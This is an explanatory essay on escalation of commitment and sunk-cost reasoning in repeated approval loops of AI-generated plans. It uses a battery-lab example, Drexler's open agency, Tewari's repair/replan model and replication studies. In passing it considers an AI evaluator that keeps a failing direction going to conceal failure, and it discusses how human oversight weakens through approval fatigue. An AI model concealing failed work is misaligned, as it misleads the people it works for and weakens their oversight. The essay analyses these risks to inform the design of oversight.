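# Escalation of commitment in the repeated approval of AI plans

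## What an approval loop is and what momentum in it would mean

An approval loop is a repeating sequence in which one part of a system proposes plans, an evaluator (a person or an AI model) approves one, others carry it out, and the results inform the next proposals. Companies and ministries have long used such loops for annual budgets and project reviews, and developers can now build them largely out of AI models. The evaluator could favour a line of work because earlier rounds approved and funded it. Since the 1970s, psychologists and management researchers have studied a closely related bias called escalation of commitment, which is continuing or increasing investment in a failing course of action because of earlier investment or decisions. Most of their experiments cover only one or two decisions, so claims about its effects over ten or twenty rounds of AI-written plans are mostly inferences.

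### One cycle, step by step

A laboratory might use an AI pipeline to plan its battery research once a quarter. Each quarter would then be one cycle, or one pass through the approval loop.

The cycle begins with the generator, the part of the system that proposes plans. Here it is a language model, and its prompt contains the laboratory's goal (a cheaper battery that lasts longer, say), the budget and a summary of the work so far. It writes a dozen proposals. Each belongs to a direction, which is a line of work that successive plans continue. Some proposals continue direction A, which is one battery chemistry, and others would open direction B, which is another. The evaluator reads the proposals, perhaps with criticism from other models, and approves one. Technicians and specialised software spend the quarter carrying it out. The pipeline then files the measurements and the accounts, and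 adds to the approval record, which holds the verdicts, scores and reasons from earlier cycles that an evaluator can see. The next prompt draws on those files, and the generator starts again.

This laboratory has chosen direction A ten quarters in a row, spending $2 million each quarter and $20 million in total. The eleventh plan for A would cost another $2 million. A plan for B, which the laboratory has never funded, would cost the same amount.

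### Drexler's open agency

Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a loop much like this one as a safer way to use powerful AI. He calls it an open agency. People supply the goals as prompts, several generative models write competing plans, and independent critics help to select among them. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while other systems monitor the work and guide revisions. Drexler contrasts this with a unitary agent, a single AI system that has its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans, so that people who want to control it face one powerful and possibly deceptive opponent. His later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, has humans choose the plan with advice from AI systems. The term approval loop also covers systems in which an AI model decides whether to approve a plan.

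Even if one capable model could do everything, there are reasons to keep the roles apart. Building a factory or developing a drug takes many skills over a long time, and Drexler thinks the accountability such projects need is a reason not to merge planning, decision, execution and auditing into one opaque process. Separation is also meant to improve safety. Because somebody else has to execute the plan, the generator must write it out, and critics can then read it and reject it if the explanation is poor. *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, another of his essays, adds that no single proposal, evaluation or action should carry high stakes. The arrangement is supposed to withstand the serious mistakes that models in the loop will occasionally make.

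Drexler is describing roles, however, and a single large model could fill all of them under different prompts, so the roles may share the same habits of judgment.

The system also deliberately discards most of the plans the generator writes. It makes sense to request many plans and keep one, because a generative model gives different outputs for different prompts and random seeds, and *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* points out that another iteration takes computing time rather than salaried work. But selection then has a large influence on the direction of the project. With twelve proposals a quarter, the battery laboratory has discarded 110 of 120 plans over its ten cycles, and a slight bias in the evaluator could have affected each choice.

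### How the past could get into the verdict

In theory, an open agency leaves little room for such momentum, because no component needs a lasting goal. The generator answers a prompt, and the evaluator compares the plans it is given. *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* recommends episodic tasks, in which an unchanged model treats each job as an independent trial. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* goes further and describes the natural arrangement as "history-blind, single-move decisions". It does so while arguing that question-answering AI systems would find it hard to collude, but the assumption matters just as much for approving plans. A history-blind evaluator would judge the eleventh plan for A the same way as a first plan with the same merits.

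But the same design calls for people and models to update plans in response to interim results, so somebody has to see those results. *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* accepts persistent memory where a task needs it, and suggests storing information in a form that people can interpret and audit. That is sensible, but even if every entry in the laboratory's files were true and legible, an evaluator who opened them to check A's latest measurements would still learn that A has won ten times and cost $20 million. If that knowledge sways the verdict, A can persist from quarter to quarter even though nobody in the loop is trying to keep it going. Whether this would amount to the loop having a goal depends on how the effect adds up over cycles. History can also reach the generator, since Drexler mentions precedents among the things that a planning prompt might include.

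The $20 million is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. Every project that has begun has sunk costs, and the mistake is to let them influence the choice. Staw (1981) gives the standard rule, which is to commit resources when future benefits exceed future costs and to ignore past losses that will not recur. An option's forward-looking value is its future benefits minus its future costs. Suppose the next quarter of A would bring $3 million in benefits and the next quarter of B $4 million, at a cost of $2 million each. Their forward-looking values are $1 million and $2 million, so B is the better choice regardless of how much the laboratory has already spent on A.

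People often don't choose that way. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) defines the sunk cost effect as a greater tendency to continue an endeavour after investing money, effort or time in it. It gives the example of two friends with tickets to a football game on the night of a blizzard. The friend who won his ticket in a contest would rather stay home, but the one who paid twelve dollars insists on going, even though the snow is the same for both and his money is spent whether or not he goes.

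Escalation of commitment concerns failing projects specifically, and it also involves responsibility for the earlier choice. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students role-play an investment decision, and varied both their personal responsibility and how the decision turned out. He suggested that bad results can make people commit more, when one would expect them to turn back.

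Momentum in an approval loop is how much a direction's past approvals and spending change its chance of being approved again when its future costs, its benefits and the evidence about them stay the same. The direction doesn't have to be failing. Direction A might be doing moderately well and still take money from something better every quarter. That kind of loss is probably harder to spot than a failing project, because nothing visibly goes wrong.

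Path dependence is a still broader process, in which early, sometimes accidental, choices shape which later options are available or attractive. It can arise without any bias. If the laboratory bought a furnace for A in the first quarter and the furnace makes A cheaper to pursue in the eleventh, the early choice has shaped the later one, but an evaluator who takes the furnace into account is reasoning correctly. Established directions often have such advantages, which are good reasons to continue. Momentum is any tendency to favor the established direction that remains after the evaluator has accounted for them.

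### A test for momentum

The definition leads directly to an experiment. Show evaluators the same plan with the same future costs, benefits and evidence, vary only the history, and compare the approval rates:

momentum = P(approve | plan, with the history) − P(approve | same plan, without the history)

Suppose 200 evaluators, or 200 fresh runs of an AI model, judge the battery laboratory's eleventh plan for A. Half of them read the plan along with its actual history. The other half read the same plan but are told that a partner institute did the earlier work and handed over its data and equipment for free, and that this laboratory has never voted on A before. If 80 of the first hundred approve and 60 of the second hundred do, the momentum is 20 percentage points. It could also be negative, if evaluators who know the actual history feel that it is time to try something other than A.

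The data and equipment are free because the experiment would otherwise compare a direction that has ten quarters of knowledge behind it with one that has none. A preference for the first would then be unsurprising. Past verdicts raise the same problem, since earlier evaluators may have known something that the files omit, so both groups need everything those evaluators knew. The plan should also be borderline. If everybody approves an excellent plan under either history, the difference is zero, but that result would not show whether history matters in harder cases.

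Arkes and Blumer ran an experiment close to this. They asked college students to imagine being president of an airline that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor started selling one that was faster and far more economical. When asked whether to spend the last 10% of the funds, 41 of 48 students (85%) said yes. Other students read about the same competitor, but in their version the company had spent nothing on such a plane and an employee suggested using the last $1 million of research funds to build one. Of these 60 students, 10 (17%) said yes.

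The gap is striking, but momentum may not explain all of it. In the first story another million buys a $10 million plane, and in the second it buys a $1 million plane, which students might reasonably expect to be worse. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and ran the second story again with $10 million in place of $1 million. Again 10 of 60 said yes. This change addresses the worry about a cheap plane, but it also raises the remaining cost from $1 million to $10 million, so neither comparison keeps both the finished product and the remaining cost the same. A story about a company that inherits a nearly finished plane for nothing would do so. Arkes and Blumer concede that it is virtually impossible to rule out every other explanation in stories this complex. The result is good evidence that past spending matters, but weaker evidence of how much.

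They also asked new groups of students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average was 41 out of 100 among students whose scenario included the sunk cost and 34 among the others. In the test, "the same evidence" must therefore mean the same documents. If an evaluator reads identical data more hopefully because money has already been spent, that optimism is one of the ways momentum works, and a tester who corrected for it would hide part of the effect.

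History has several components, and a tester can vary them separately. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) varies only who made the earlier decision. A language model reads about a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, then rates its intention to change the decision on an 11-point percentage scale. The decision is the model's own in one version and an independent actor's in the other. A tester could also vary spending, the number of past approvals or the time since the last one, each on its own. This procedure and the plane experiment each measure a single verdict instead of running a loop, so neither shows how repetition affects the verdict.

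### Trust, habit and deference

Ten approvals in a row are weak evidence of momentum by themselves, because other things also produce long runs of yes.

One is trust earned by good results. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users shift towards approving its actions automatically, but they also interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. They seem to have learned when to watch. The study itself, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that some of the shift may come from users adjusting the default settings to their taste rather than from trust. Such trust rests on evidence about how well the next piece of work is likely to go. Both groups in the momentum test see the same results, so trust alone should not create a gap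 between them.

Habit is a worse reason to keep approving plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for the state in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. It also describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. They blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. These are Anthropic's own figures, published in support of an automated check it wanted users to adopt, but the decline is consistent with fatigue. A fatigued reviewer would approve a plan for B as readily as a plan for A, so including an unfamiliar or plainly bad plan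 among those under review would help detect habit. Habit may affect the approval of plans less than that of small permissions, since users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, though plans also give a reader more to object to.

Automation bias, or deference to a machine's advice, can also lead to repeated approval. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that set out to compare how well physicians diagnosed after erroneous recommendations from a language model and after error-free ones. The physicians could choose whether to use the model. A physician who adopts a wrong recommendation in such a trial is following advice, with no earlier investment to protect. Similarly, a human evaluator in the battery laboratory might approve A every quarter because an AI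 adviser ranks it first, and would approve B if the ranking changed, whatever the laboratory had spent. Changing the advice while keeping the history the same would reveal this. But if the adviser read the approval record before ranking the plans, the ranking itself could reflect momentum, which the evaluator would merely pass on, so the adviser would need to be tested as well.

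## When continuing an earlier direction is justified

Suppose the battery laboratory has spent $20 million on direction A and must decide whether to finish it. Finishing would cost another $6 million and return $9 million, so A's forward-looking value is $3 million. Direction B would cost $4 million and return $8 million, so its forward-looking value is $4 million. If the laboratory can afford only one, it should choose B, which would leave it $1 million better off than finishing A.

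This comparison leaves out the $20 million because it is gone either way. Including it would not change the difference between the options. Counting from the first quarter, the laboratory ends up $17 million down if it finishes A and $16 million down if it switches to B, which is still a difference of $1 million. Errors arise when an evaluator counts the $20 million against only one option. An evaluator who feels that leaving A would waste the money is in effect charging it to B. If the evaluator instead adds it to A's cost, A looks like a $26 million project with a $9 million return, and would be rejected even if the remaining cost fell to almost nothing.

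Steele (1996), criticising the philosopher Robert Nozick's defence of sunk costs, argues from opportunity cost that only avoidable costs count, because the cost of an action is whatever one gives up by taking it.

A small change in expected costs or benefits can reverse the answer. If A needs only $4 million more, its forward-looking value rises to $5 million, which is $1 million more than B's. As with the furnace, the low remaining cost is the reason to continue, even though past spending may explain why it is low.

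Or suppose that A still needs $6 million, but leaving it would cost $1.5 million in contract penalties and retraining. This is a switching cost, a future cost of leaving the present direction. It reduces B's value to $2.5 million, which makes A better by $500,000. A switching cost counts only if staying avoids it. If the laboratory would have to pay the same $1.5 million after finishing A, the cost applies to both options and B is better again. Resale value favors switching. If the laboratory could sell the furnace for $1 million on leaving A, that part of the $20 million was never sunk, and B's original advantage grows to $2 million.

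Biologists have had to make the same distinction. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online essay, recounts a dispute over why a parent short of resources would favour its older offspring. Robert Trivers attributed this to the larger investment already made, while Richard Dawkins and T. R. Carlisle argued that the older offspring needs less care from now on. Maestripieri and Alleva (1991) tested the two explanations against each other in mice. Some mothers nursed eight pups for eight days, then lost four of them a few hours before a male intruder arrived. They defended the litter no harder than mothers who had only nursed four, while mothers who still had eight defended harder. This design is much like the test for momentum, and it found no sign of momentum in the mice.

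### Waiting under uncertainty

The comparison so far treats A's $9 million return as known. Suppose instead that A is equally likely to return $15 million or $3 million, which still averages $9 million, and that a $500,000 test would show which next quarter. If the test shows $15 million, the laboratory finishes A for a gain of $9 million. If it shows $3 million, the laboratory switches to B for a gain of $4 million. The average gain, minus the cost of the test, is $6 million, so testing first yields $2 million more on average than moving to B today.

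Continuing A for another quarter is therefore right even though A has the lower expected value. The extra value comes from being able to choose after the result arrives, and economists call it option value. It exists only if B will still be available next quarter and the result could change the decision. If A's possible returns were $9.5 million and $8.5 million, B would be better in either case and the test would be worthless. The second condition matters in an approval loop because an evaluator who likes A can nearly always find one more test to wait for.

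Uncertainty can also make the conditions for starting something differ from the conditions for stopping it. The economist Avinash Dixit's *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) is a standard treatment of this difference. Hysteresis here means that the best choice depends on the state left by past choices as well as on present conditions.

Suppose a pilot production line costs $3 million to set up and another $3 million to restart after a closure. It will lose $500,000 this quarter. The market will then either recover, making a working line worth $4 million, or collapse, in which case the owner can close the line for free. The two outcomes are equally likely.

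A laboratory that already has the line expects to gain $1.5 million by keeping it open, which is half of $4 million minus this quarter's loss. If it closed the line now and restarted after a recovery, it would expect to gain only $500,000, half of $1 million, so it should keep the line open despite the loss. A laboratory without a line faces the same market but should wait, because it would expect to lose $1.5 million by building now and to gain $500,000 by waiting for a recovery.

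The owner's decision to keep the line open doesn't depend on sunk costs, because a laboratory that had been given the line for free would keep it open too. "Would we start this today?" is therefore a poor question for an evaluator to ask about an existing direction, because it treats work already done as if it still had to be done. A better question is whether the laboratory would continue if it had just inherited the project in its present condition.

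### Tewari's model of changing a plan

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents whose plans break partway through, for example because an airline cancels a flight. The paper is theoretical, and its numerical results come from computing the model, not from experiments on deployed agents. Tewari, the sole author, works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses possible holdings in the area.

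The agent can repair the plan, replan from scratch, or abandon the goal and take an outside option, such as handing the problem to a person. The payoffs are:

repair = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ · n · δ_R(d)

replan = V − c_P − σ · n · δ_P

abandon = W

V is the value of completing the best plan now available, and W is the value of the outside option. The depth of the damage, d, is the share of the plan's n actions that are broken or depend on broken ones. Repair costs c_R(d) and leaves a plan that is worse than a fresh one by Δ(d), and both grow with d. Replanning costs a fixed c_P. Each changed action also costs σ, which Tewari calls the stability price, because other people or agents may have arranged their work around the old plan. The two δ terms give the amount of change per action in the plan, and a repair never changes more than a fresh plan does.

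With Tewari's baseline numbers, the best plan for 30 actions is worth 40, and replanning reduces that value by 3. If a disruption affects half of the plan and nobody relies on the old plan, the penalty per change, σ, is zero. Replanning is then worth 37 and repair about 34.6, so the agent should replan. If σ is 0.25, the 24 changes in the new plan reduce its value by another 6, to 31. Repair involves fewer than 4 changes and is still worth about 33.6, so the agent should repair the old plan even though it is inferior. The two options are equally good when σ is about 0.12.

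In general, the best policy is a threshold on the depth of damage. The agent repairs shallow damage and replans after deep damage. If a fresh plan is worth less than the outside option, the agent instead abandons the goal once repair is worth less too. In the example, the agent switches from repairing to replanning at a depth of about 0.32 when σ is zero and about 0.65 when σ is 0.25. A long chain of actions crosses the threshold after much less initial damage than several short ones. If all 30 actions form a single chain, one randomly broken action affects 15.5 of them on average, counting itself, compared with 5.5 in three separate chains of ten.

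Language models can produce new plans with little effort. As c_P and σ both approach zero, the threshold does too, and the agent should replan at every disturbance. Tewari concludes that once planning takes no effort, the only reason left to keep a plan is that other people rely on it. For approval loops, this suggests that if a dozen new proposals are generated each quarter, the effort of devising an alternative is no longer a reason to stay with A. The comparison is loose because the threshold model has one agent revising one plan, not an evaluator choosing among rival directions.

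A second version of the model lets problems build up over time and gives each revision a minimum cost. Suppose a plan's flaws cost 0.1 per cycle, ten cycles remain, and any revision costs 3 in review and coordination. Tolerating the flaws costs 1, so the agent should leave the plan alone, even though it would never choose that plan when starting afresh. If the flaws grew to cost 0.5 per cycle, tolerating them would cost 5, and the agent should revise. Each repair also has to work around the earlier ones, which adds to what Tewari calls patch debt. When this debt outweighs the savings from repair, the agent should rebuild at its next revision. If the debt never grows that large, patching forever can be optimal.

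None of this counts as momentum under the test, since every term is a present or future burden. The weak point is σ, the penalty per change. It is supposed to represent the burden of coordination and oversight, but the model doesn't derive it from anything, and Tewari describes it as a policy choice. With the baseline numbers, a σ of about 0.67 makes repair at least as good as replanning even when the whole plan is ruined. An evaluator attached to A could justify almost anything by asserting a high enough σ, so whoever sets it should be able to name the people who rely on the plan and estimate how much a change would burden them.

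The supporting evidence is also limited. A separate program checked the model's propositions on thousands of random cases and found no violations, but this tests the algebra, not the assumptions. Published planning experiments support the assumption that repairing a plan changes less of it than replanning does. Tewari cites a benchmark of travel-planning agents in which repair-style methods preserved 86–92% of an itinerary, while replanning preserved 57–65%.

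### Defences of honouring sunk costs

Everything above is consistent with ignoring sunk costs, but some philosophers and economists argue that giving weight to past spending can be reasonable. Their arguments concern people and firms, and some apply better than others to an evaluator that has full records and no reputation to protect.

Thomas Kelly argues in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that present actions can redeem past ones. People can't change what happened, but they can still affect whether it led to anything. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of his examples, in which someone prefers that other people's significant sacrifices for something valuable not be in vain. That preference is a view about what is worth bringing about, and it doesn't look like a miscalculation.

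Brian (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that Kelly needs a theory of which past actions are worth redeeming, because without one, any expense could call for further expense. *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) partly answers this by arguing that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but that an investment isn't sunk if we can still change what it contributes to our lives as agents who pursue goals over time. This may help a person decide whether to finish a doctorate, but it gives less guidance to a laboratory choosing a battery.

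Even on Kelly's terms, the case for A is weaker than it first appears. A sacrifice is redeemed by contributing to the valuable result, which here is a better battery. If A fails, finishing it redeems nothing, whereas measurements from A that help B succeed would redeem some of the work. An AI evaluator that has made no sacrifices itself can't dismiss the argument just for that reason, since Kelly's example concerns the sacrifices of others. If the laboratory's staff or funders value seeing A completed, they should list that among the goals and say how much they would pay for it. The evaluator can then count it as a future benefit instead of inferring it from past spending.

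In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), Doody notes that people feel pressure from sunk costs in some situations and not in others. Someone who paid $100 for an opera ticket may feel pressure to go despite preferring to stay home, but someone who rented an expensive raincoat for a camping trip feels no urge to wear it in sunshine. Doody's explanation is that going to the opera can hide the mistake of buying the ticket, because nobody else knows how the ticket holder feels that evening, while wearing a raincoat under a clear sky makes the mistake of renting it obvious.

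People want to hide diachronic misfortune, Doody's term for having made a series of choices that turned out worse, by their own standards, than another series they could have made. A rational person can suffer it, since good decisions sometimes turn out badly. But people look for partners who are predictable and successful, and they often have little besides results to judge by. Doody thinks people have therefore come to want a flattering story about themselves for its own sake, much as they enjoy sweetness even without the calories, and that it is reasonable to act on this desire.

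An obvious reply is that the reason to continue is then reputation, not the money already spent. Doody illustrates this with opera tickets that explode if they go unused. Attending would be sensible, but hardly because of what the tickets cost. Doody answers that past spending is much more closely connected to the story people tell about themselves than a ticket is to a bomb, and that if honouring sunk costs excludes such motives, then probably nobody ever does it. The disagreement seems to be partly about what "honouring sunk costs" means.

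Another objection that Doody considers is more important for approval loops. If everybody knows that a decision was well reasoned, admitting that it turned out badly reveals no flaw in whoever made it. Doody replies that such cases are rare, and that people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes even when they know the reasoning. But a loop with a complete approval record is one of those rare cases, and an evaluator without a reputation has nothing to protect from unfair judgment. The laboratory also needs to know when A has failed, so an evaluator that kept A going to conceal the failure would harm the people it works for. Doody also concedes that the business textbooks are right for someone whose main aim is to make money.

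A known dislike of waste can make commitments believable. The Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of someone who convinces a doubtful friend that they will attend a concert by showing that they have already bought a ticket. A supplier might likewise build a plant for A's materials only if it expects the laboratory to persist with A. But as Doody notes of Nozick's similar argument, showing that this tendency is useful is different from showing that the particular concert is worth attending. The laboratory could instead reassure its supplier by agreeing to a cancellation fee. The evaluator would then count the fee as a switching cost and wouldn't need any special attachment to A.

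Persistence also makes sense when nobody can rank the options. The business school IESE describes a paper by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie, who suggest that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete and that sticking with an earlier choice gives them consistency. If A's battery would be cheaper but B's would last longer, and the laboratory has no view on how to weigh price against lifetime, staying with A at least avoids switching back and forth. An AI evaluator could reasonably do the same. This argument no longer applies once one option is better by the laboratory's own standards, as B is in the original example.

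R. Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon treat past spending partly as information. In passages quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, they point out that if a project isn't finished on a given budget, that is evidence about how much more it needs. Which way the evidence points depends on the hazard, the chance that the next round of spending completes the project given that earlier rounds did not.

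Suppose A is certain to succeed in one of ten quarters, and each quarter is equally likely. Its chance of success is 10% in the first quarter and, after nine failures, 100% in the tenth, so nine quarters of spending without success are a reason to continue. Suppose instead that A is either sound, with an even chance of succeeding each quarter, or impossible, and that the laboratory starts out thinking these equally likely. The chance of success in the coming quarter is then 25% at the outset, about 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so each failure strengthens the case for abandoning A. McAfee and his co-authors note that past investment is irrelevant only if the hazard is exactly constant. They add that when little time remains, a new project has less time to repay the cost of trying it out.

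These points apply fully to an AI evaluator, since they concern what will happen next, but the evaluator risks counting them twice. A good forecast of A's remaining cost will already reflect every failed quarter in the files, so giving A extra credit for the $20 million on top of that forecast uses the same evidence again.

McAfee and his co-authors also argue from reputation. As Baliga and Ely (2011) summarise the argument in *Mnemonomics*, an agent who reverses course on an initial investment loses standing, so persisting is worthwhile. But it may be worthwhile only for the agent, since a manager who continues A to protect a career does so with the laboratory's money. The argument is a reason to expect escalation from human evaluators, but it does not justify escalation by an evaluator without a reputation.

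In Baliga and Ely's model of forgetting, an investor forecasts a project's value, pays to start it, and only later learns what finishing it will cost. An investor who remembers the forecast should finish whenever the remaining cost is no higher than the forecast value, regardless of the starting cost. But people often remember what they spent better than why they spent it. For an investor who has forgotten the forecast, a high starting cost is a clue that the project once looked valuable enough to justify it.

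Suppose payoff forecasts range evenly from zero to $20 million, and an investor starts a project if the forecast covers the starting cost plus an expected $4 million to finish. Later, the investor remembers the starting cost but not the forecast. A project that cost $2 million to start must have had a forecast of at least $6 million, and $13 million on average. For a project that cost $10 million to start, the minimum is $14 million and the average is $17 million. If finishing either one turns out to cost $15 million, the investor should finish the project that cost more to start and abandon the other. A high starting cost can also be a reason to abandon a project, because costly drilling for oil may be a sign that extracting it will be costly too. Baliga and Ely found partial support in an experiment, where people favoured projects with high starting costs when they had to remember the payoff,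 and leaned against them when the payoff was shown to them.

The best objection to using this defence in an approval loop is that, under the theory itself, the starting cost should have no effect on an evaluator with full memory. An evaluator that can read the original forecast doesn't need to infer it from the accounts. But records are often incomplete. A fresh run of an AI model remembers nothing from earlier cycles, and if the laboratory's files hold verdicts and invoices but no forecasts or reasons, the $20 million is evidence that earlier evaluators thought A was promising. Companies face the same problem when executives leave. Baliga and Ely point to Lou Gerstner, who took over IBM in 1993 and continued his predecessor's restructuring. They think he sensibly relied on a plan that preserved knowledge the company had otherwise lost.

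Even so, ten approvals are weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. If each evaluator approved A partly because earlier ones had, most of the information comes from the earliest approvals, and all ten may depend on one forecast from the first quarter.

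## How people escalate commitment and whether a new evaluator avoids it

An evaluator who can read the original forecasts has little reason to count the $20 million in direction A's favour. People may count it anyway, and a common recommendation is to have somebody else make the next decision. An approval loop built from AI models can do this automatically, because each verdict can come from a fresh run that has never approved anything. A new evaluator should avoid escalation if people escalate because they made the earlier decision. But if they escalate because they know how much money has been spent, a new evaluator who reads the accounts is just as likely to escalate.

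### Staw's investment experiment

Staw's 1976 experiment was a role-play in two stages. The business students played a financial executive at a company with falling earnings, whose directors had decided to put more money into developing either its consumer products or its industrial products. Some students chose between the two and wrote a brief justification, while others read that somebody else had chosen. Everyone then saw how both product lines had done over the next five years. In one version, the line that got the money had become profitable while the other kept losing money, and in the other version the results were reversed. The students then divided another $20 million between the two lines however they liked.

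In the four conditions, the earlier choice was either the student's own or someone else's, and it had either succeeded or failed. Students gave a failing line far more money when they had chosen it themselves. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) describes the same pattern in earlier research. After bad news about an investment, managers put more additional money into it if they had made the original decision themselves than if a colleague had.

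Funding a failing line isn't necessarily a mistake, because a struggling business may need money more than a healthy one does. But the company's situation was the same whoever chose the line, so it can't explain the difference in funding between students who had chosen the line and students who had inherited it. Staw proposed that people who feel responsible for a bad result want to justify the decision behind it.

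This comparison covers only part of what the test for momentum would measure. The whole effect of history can be split in two:

momentum = [P(approve | own history) − P(approve | inherited history)] + [P(approve | inherited history) − P(approve | no history)]

Replacing the evaluator removes the extra commitment that comes from having made the earlier decision, but not any commitment that comes from knowing about it. In Staw's experiment, the students who inherited a decision still knew that the company had backed one line for five years, and there was no comparison group without an earlier decision. The experiment can therefore show that replacing the evaluator helps, but not how strongly a new evaluator would still lean toward the earlier choice.

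### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer tested whether having spent money affects people's later choices when they have no bad decision to defend. In their best-known experiment, the first 60 buyers of 1982–83 season tickets to the Ohio University theatre were charged $15, $13 or $8, in an order randomised beforehand. The ticket seller explained the lower prices as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer then counted ticket stubs to measure attendance. They excluded six people who had bought as couples, because couples would decide together whether to go.

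Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Once everyone had tickets, going to a play cost every group the same, so the price they had paid should not have affected attendance. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the groups no longer differed significantly. Arkes and Blumer conclude that the effect lasted about six months.

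The result is suggestive but weak. The differences in the first half of the season are significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in the predicted direction alone. On a two-tailed test they would miss the usual 5% threshold. Oddly, the $13 and $8 groups also behaved almost identically, although the first had spent over 60% more. Perhaps getting any discount made the plays seem less worth seeing. If the effect does fade with time, an approval loop might keep renewing it, because each cycle adds new spending, whereas the theatregoers paid only once. This is an inference that the theatre study doesn't test.

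The questionnaire studies are easier to run but have problems of their own. In one, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and then a $50 trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket could be sold or returned. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose the $100 trip. This may not be purely a sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer also asked 86 students to imagine that they had won a free trip and could choose either destination. These students were told what each trip was worth but had spent nothing, and 44 of them (51%) chose the $100 trip. They may have assumed that a more expensive trip must be better, and the students who had paid may have assumed so too.

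A question about two identical frozen dinners avoids this difficulty. Students imagined buying one on sale for $3 and the other at the regular price of $5, cooking both, and then learning that their guest was ill. They could eat only one and couldn't save the other. Most of the 89 students had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. Since the dinners were the same, throwing away the $5 one could feel more wasteful but couldn't actually be more wasteful.

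Another pair of stories is closer to choosing between directions. In both, the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 when a bankrupt competitor offers a much better press for $10,000. When the owner had spent the $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students (77%) would buy the competitor's press. When the owner had spent it on a press, 43 of 81 (53%) would, although the competitor's press was faster than the owner's by the same percentage in both stories. Arkes and Blumer got the same result after adjusting the stories so that the absolute speeds matched too. Past spending here made some people refuse a good alternative, rather than continue a failing project. In the same way, a battery laboratory that had just bought a furnace for direction A might reject a cheap and better one for direction B.

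Learning about sunk costs didn't seem to help. Arkes and Blumer tested 61 economics students who had studied the concept earlier in the term. Their own professor handed out the ski question in class. Twenty of them chose the $100 trip, as did 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. Doubts about what the ski question measures weaken this evidence.

### Failed and partial replications

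Researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) gave his vignette in Polish to 425 people and kept the 365 who took a plausible amount of time, a sample about one and a half times the size of Staw's. Participants put more money into whichever line had done well. Whether they had made the first decision themselves explained almost none of the variation in how much they gave (p = 0.83), and they did not give extra money to a failing line because they had chosen it.

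The absence of a responsibility effect could mean that people don't escalate in this task, or that they treat an inherited decision as their own and escalate just as much. Białek and colleagues reject the second explanation because participants gave more to successful lines than to failing ones. That rules out a commitment strong enough to outweigh the results, but a weaker one could have gone undetected. Suppose that people with no history to consider would give a failing line $7 million of the $20 million, and that people who know it is the established choice would give it $9 million. Both groups would still favour the successful line, so detecting the extra $2 million would require a comparison group with no history to consider.

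Białek and colleagues made one deliberate change to Staw's procedure. They dropped the step in which students had to justify their first choice in writing, because writing about a choice also makes people remember it better. If writing down reasons helps commit people to a decision, dropping this step could have weakened the effect. An approval loop that makes evaluators record their reasons would be more like Staw's experiment in this respect.

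Other attempts have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues list one that found escalation in simulated managerial decisions, one that found none in marketing, and one that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. Singer and Singer (1986) reproduced only the condition in which people had chosen the failing division themselves. Some participants cut its funding, others split the money about evenly, and none of the groups escalated. But the study is weak evidence about responsibility because it had no participants who inherited the choice, and an even split could still be more than a newcomer would have given. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw in a preregistered study, in which the methods and analyses were filed before the data were collected.

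The evidence for the broader sunk cost effect is also uneven. Białek and colleagues cite a successful replication from 2021, but also a 2020 study in which the same participants showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical stories and the reverse when they made real choices in a behavioural task. The 2020 result should lower confidence in any percentage taken from a story about an airline. People may say they would finish the plane because finishing things sounds responsible, then behave differently when the outcome affects them. A human evaluator in an approval loop makes real decisions, but usually with somebody else's money, so the job falls somewhere between the hypothetical stories and the behavioural task.

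### Why people escalate

Each of the main explanations predicts something different about an evaluator who arrives after the money has gone.

If people escalate to justify their own decisions, a newcomer has nothing to justify and should judge the project on its merits. This is the theory behind the advice to change decision-makers. It also predicts that escalation will return if the newcomer identifies with the person who made the original decision.

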